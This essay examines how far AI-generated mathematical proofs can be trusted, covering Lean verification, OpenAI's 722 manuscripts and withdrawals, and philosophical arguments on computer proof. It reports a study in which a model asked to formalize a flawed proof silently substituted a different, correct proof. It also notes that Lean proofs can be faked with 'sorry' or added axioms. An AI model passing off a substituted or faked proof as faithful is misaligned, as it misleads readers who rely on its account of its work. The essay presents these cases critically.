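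Whether a proof is valid doesn't depend on what wrote it. A language model with hundreds of billions of weights can propose the steps, as long as people understand the kernel that checks them. A writer can still cheat, for example by using "sorry" to skip a step or by adding an assumption as a new axiom, so anyone who relies on a Lean proof should check for both.

Translating a proof into Lean used to be slow. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026) quotes an estimate from 2005 that one page of an undergraduate textbook takes a forty-hour week to translate. If a page of research takes twenty times as long, which is a guess, a 166-page paper would take 132,800 hours. OpenAI needed 17 hours to translate a paper of that length in September 2026, when it announced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow.

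### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the manuscripts form 372 families of related results, and the model had attempted roughly 4,000 problems. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says that the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. The company also released summaries of the model's reasoning for ten results and Lean versions of many of the proofs.

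In August, OpenAI published ten results with a formal proof of each, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026). Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that in October OpenAI gave formal proofs for only about 42 per cent of the main results. OpenAI warned that some of the others might contain errors.

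The day after releasing 722 manuscripts, OpenAI withdrew three because of a sign error. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), the error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI revised 14 more. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* says the company found the problems in an internal audit, while Infobae credits outside experts. At the end of November, Infobae still counted three withdrawals, but added that OpenAI had corrected other manuscripts whose errors had invalidated their conclusions.

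Three out of 722 is about 0.4 per cent, but the actual error rate is unknown because nobody has checked all the rest. Sutherland expects most of the results to be right or repairable, and some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worries mainly about the proofs that have no Lean version. The kernel would reject a slip such as a wrong sign, provided that the Lean proof followed the manuscript.

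### When the formal proof is a different proof

A Lean proof may not follow the manuscript it is meant to formalize. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra a bad proof of a true statement, that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The proof factored the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which is wrong, since at *x* = 0 the expression is 1 and this product is −1. They asked the model to write the argument in Lean. It returned a proof that used the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and Lean accepted it.

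The Lean proof shows that the statement is true, but not that the original argument was any good. A teacher would be in the same position if a pupil's older sister had corrected his proof while copying it out neatly.

Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, which is separate from the 722 manuscripts. In one place, the paper bounds a quantity using four extra derivatives of a function, but the closest Lean result needs five, so it is weaker. In another, the Lean version reaches a different bound by a different argument. Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the paper is wrong. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and that OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs. If so, people who read the paper to understand why the theorem is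 true are studying an argument that Lean has not checked.

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no program can faithfully translate every mathematical text into Lean. A careful reader can still compare a single paper with a single Lean file.

A mismatch in the theorem itself would do more damage than one in the proof. Suppose that someone formalised the unit distance problem and forgot to require that the points be different. He could then put 50 points in one place and 50 in another 1 unit away, which makes 2,500 pairs at that distance. The same trick gives *n*²/4 pairs for any even *n*, which would appear to disprove Erdős's conjecture. The kernel would accept the proof, because every step is valid. To catch the omission, someone who knows what Erdős meant has to read the formal statement and the definitions it uses, but not the proof, which may be thousands of times longer.

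### Tymoczko and Burge on trusting a computer

Philosophers began to argue about computer proofs after 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem, which states that any flat map can be coloured with four colours so that neighbouring countries have different colours. Appel and Haken showed that a smallest counterexample would have to contain one of well over a thousand arrangements of countries. They then used a computer to rule out each arrangement, which took more calculation than anyone could check by hand.

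Thomas Tymoczko argued in "The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance" (1979) that mathematicians had until then expected to be able to survey a proof, going over it from beginning to end. They believed that the unsurveyed part of the four-color theorem's proof was sound because a computer program had run successfully, and this evidence is more like the result of an experiment. He concluded that if the theorem counts as proved, the meaning of "proof" has changed.

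Critics answered that human proofs depend on experience too. A mathematician on page 90 of a long paper relies on her memory of having checked page 10. This is true, but she can turn back to page 10, and a colleague can read the whole paper independently. A large formal proof has too many steps for her to check them all, though she can check any one of them.

Tyler Burge's "Computer Proof, Apriori Knowledge, and Other Minds" (1998) opposes Tymoczko's conclusion. Burge distinguishes what justifies a belief from what merely makes it possible to have the belief. A student who learns a theorem from a lecture has to hear the lecturer's voice, but facts about sound are not among her grounds. Burge thinks we are entitled to accept anything we understand that someone presents to us as true, unless we have a reason to doubt it. He extends this to computers, so a person who relies on one may still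 know a theorem *a priori*, without observations forming part of her justification.

The exception for reasons to doubt now covers many cases. OpenAI's own warning is a reason to doubt any particular manuscript without a Lean version, and a model can write fluently whether or not its argument works. When the company withholds the argument, readers have even less evidence, because they have only been told that a proof exists. In October 2026, OpenAI said that its model had proved part of the Yang–Mills problem, a famous question about the mathematics behind particle physics. According to Hindustan Times, the company did not release the 1,147-page proof but gave it to five physicists, who want to be convinced of it before it is published.

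For results with a Lean version, Tymoczko describes the situation better. Mathematicians trust the kernel because people have read its code, because it has checked a great deal of mathematics, and because anyone who doubts it can write a second checker. These reasons are facts about a machine, so a formal proof still requires people to understand a mechanism. But that mechanism is a program small enough for one person to read, instead of a huge network that nobody understands. Nobody can trace how the brains of the nine mathematicians who checked the unit distance proof work, either. We trust them because of their record, and because nine people are unlikely to miss the same mistake.

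### Outputs that come without grounds

SmartCredit gives Lucie a score of 550, and her bank might label her "high risk". The score comes with no argument for her to check, and she cannot even tell from the number what it is about. Cappelen and Dever have her ask what makes 550 an assessment of her creditworthiness, since the same network, trained on other examples, could have produced scores about people's politics or favourite films.

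The bank could add a list of reasons, such as Lucie's low income and late payments, but this would help less than a proof does. Lucie could check that each item was true, but the items would only make it more likely that she would fail to repay. Something the list omits, such as a large inheritance, could outweigh them all. So it matters how the bank arrived at the list. If a program fixed the score first and then searched her file for anything that counted against her, the list would mislead even if every item were true. In a proof, working backwards from the conclusion does no harm, and mathematicians often do it.

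Google's AlphaFold program also gives conclusions without arguments. A protein is a chain of smaller molecules that folds into a particular shape, and AlphaFold predicts that shape from the order of those molecules. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told Quanta Magazine that it relies on very complex statistical associations which nobody has identified, "but they seem to work". Biologists can at least determine a protein's structure by experiment and compare it with the prediction. The bank can't check its decision about Lucie this way, because it refused her the mortgage and will never learn whether she would have repaid it.

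### Checked grounds, a good record and a known mechanism

A checked proof entitles us to believe its conclusion, but it is little evidence about the next proof from the same model. Changing or deleting the model does not affect the proof, but the proof supports its conclusion only as long as its premises stand. Hundreds of papers argue that various problems have no fast solution, assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a 1999 conjecture about how long a certain kind of logical puzzle takes to solve. According to SMARTmania's *Umělá inteligence prý vyvrátila klíčovou hypotézu z roku 1999*, OpenAI published a disproof of the hypothesis in October 2026, with a Lean version. Two of the hypothesis's originators are among those examining the disproof, and they stress that their involvement does not certify it. If the disproof is right, the arguments in those papers are still valid, but they no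 longer give anyone a reason to believe their conclusions.

If a system has been reliable, we can expect its next output to be probably right, even if it comes with no argument. A record of reliability does not explain why a particular output is right, however. The record also has to be long, because a system that fails once in a hundred cases still has about a 5 per cent chance of getting through 300 cases without a failure. It must include the failures too. Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the problems that its model did not solve, because a collection of successes does not show how often the model succeeds.

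A system's track record is misleading when new cases differ from old ones. AlphaFold may do badly on a protein unlike any that its developers had data for, and this wouldn't be evident from its past successes. SmartCredit's record has a further weakness because the system was trained on human assessors' scores. Even a perfect record would show only that SmartCredit agreed with the assessors, so if they were unfair to people like Lucie, SmartCredit would be too.

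Suppose researchers traced SmartCredit's mechanism and found that it lowers a person's score for following fans of French film. In the old cases, people who followed such fans might really have received lower scores, so the program's record could be excellent. But the researchers could predict, before any such case turned up, that the program would go wrong if French film became popular with a different sort of borrower. Mitchell says we want "the right answer for the right reason" so that we can trust a system even in fields where no one can verify each answer.

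A known mechanism therefore lets us predict what a system will do with inputs nobody has tried, including where it will fail. Anyone who knows how an eight-bit adder works can predict which sums will be too large for it. For a few small networks, researchers have used such knowledge to derive guarantees of accuracy. But whether an answer is right depends on more than the mechanism. Lucie's bank would still need evidence about who repays loans to judge whether a score was too low. Researchers may also have traced only part of the mechanism, as with Claude 3.5 Haiku's addition, and the untraced part may determine the output on an unfamiliar input. And if the bank retrains SmartCredit on newer cases, the researchers' account describes a network that is no longer in use.
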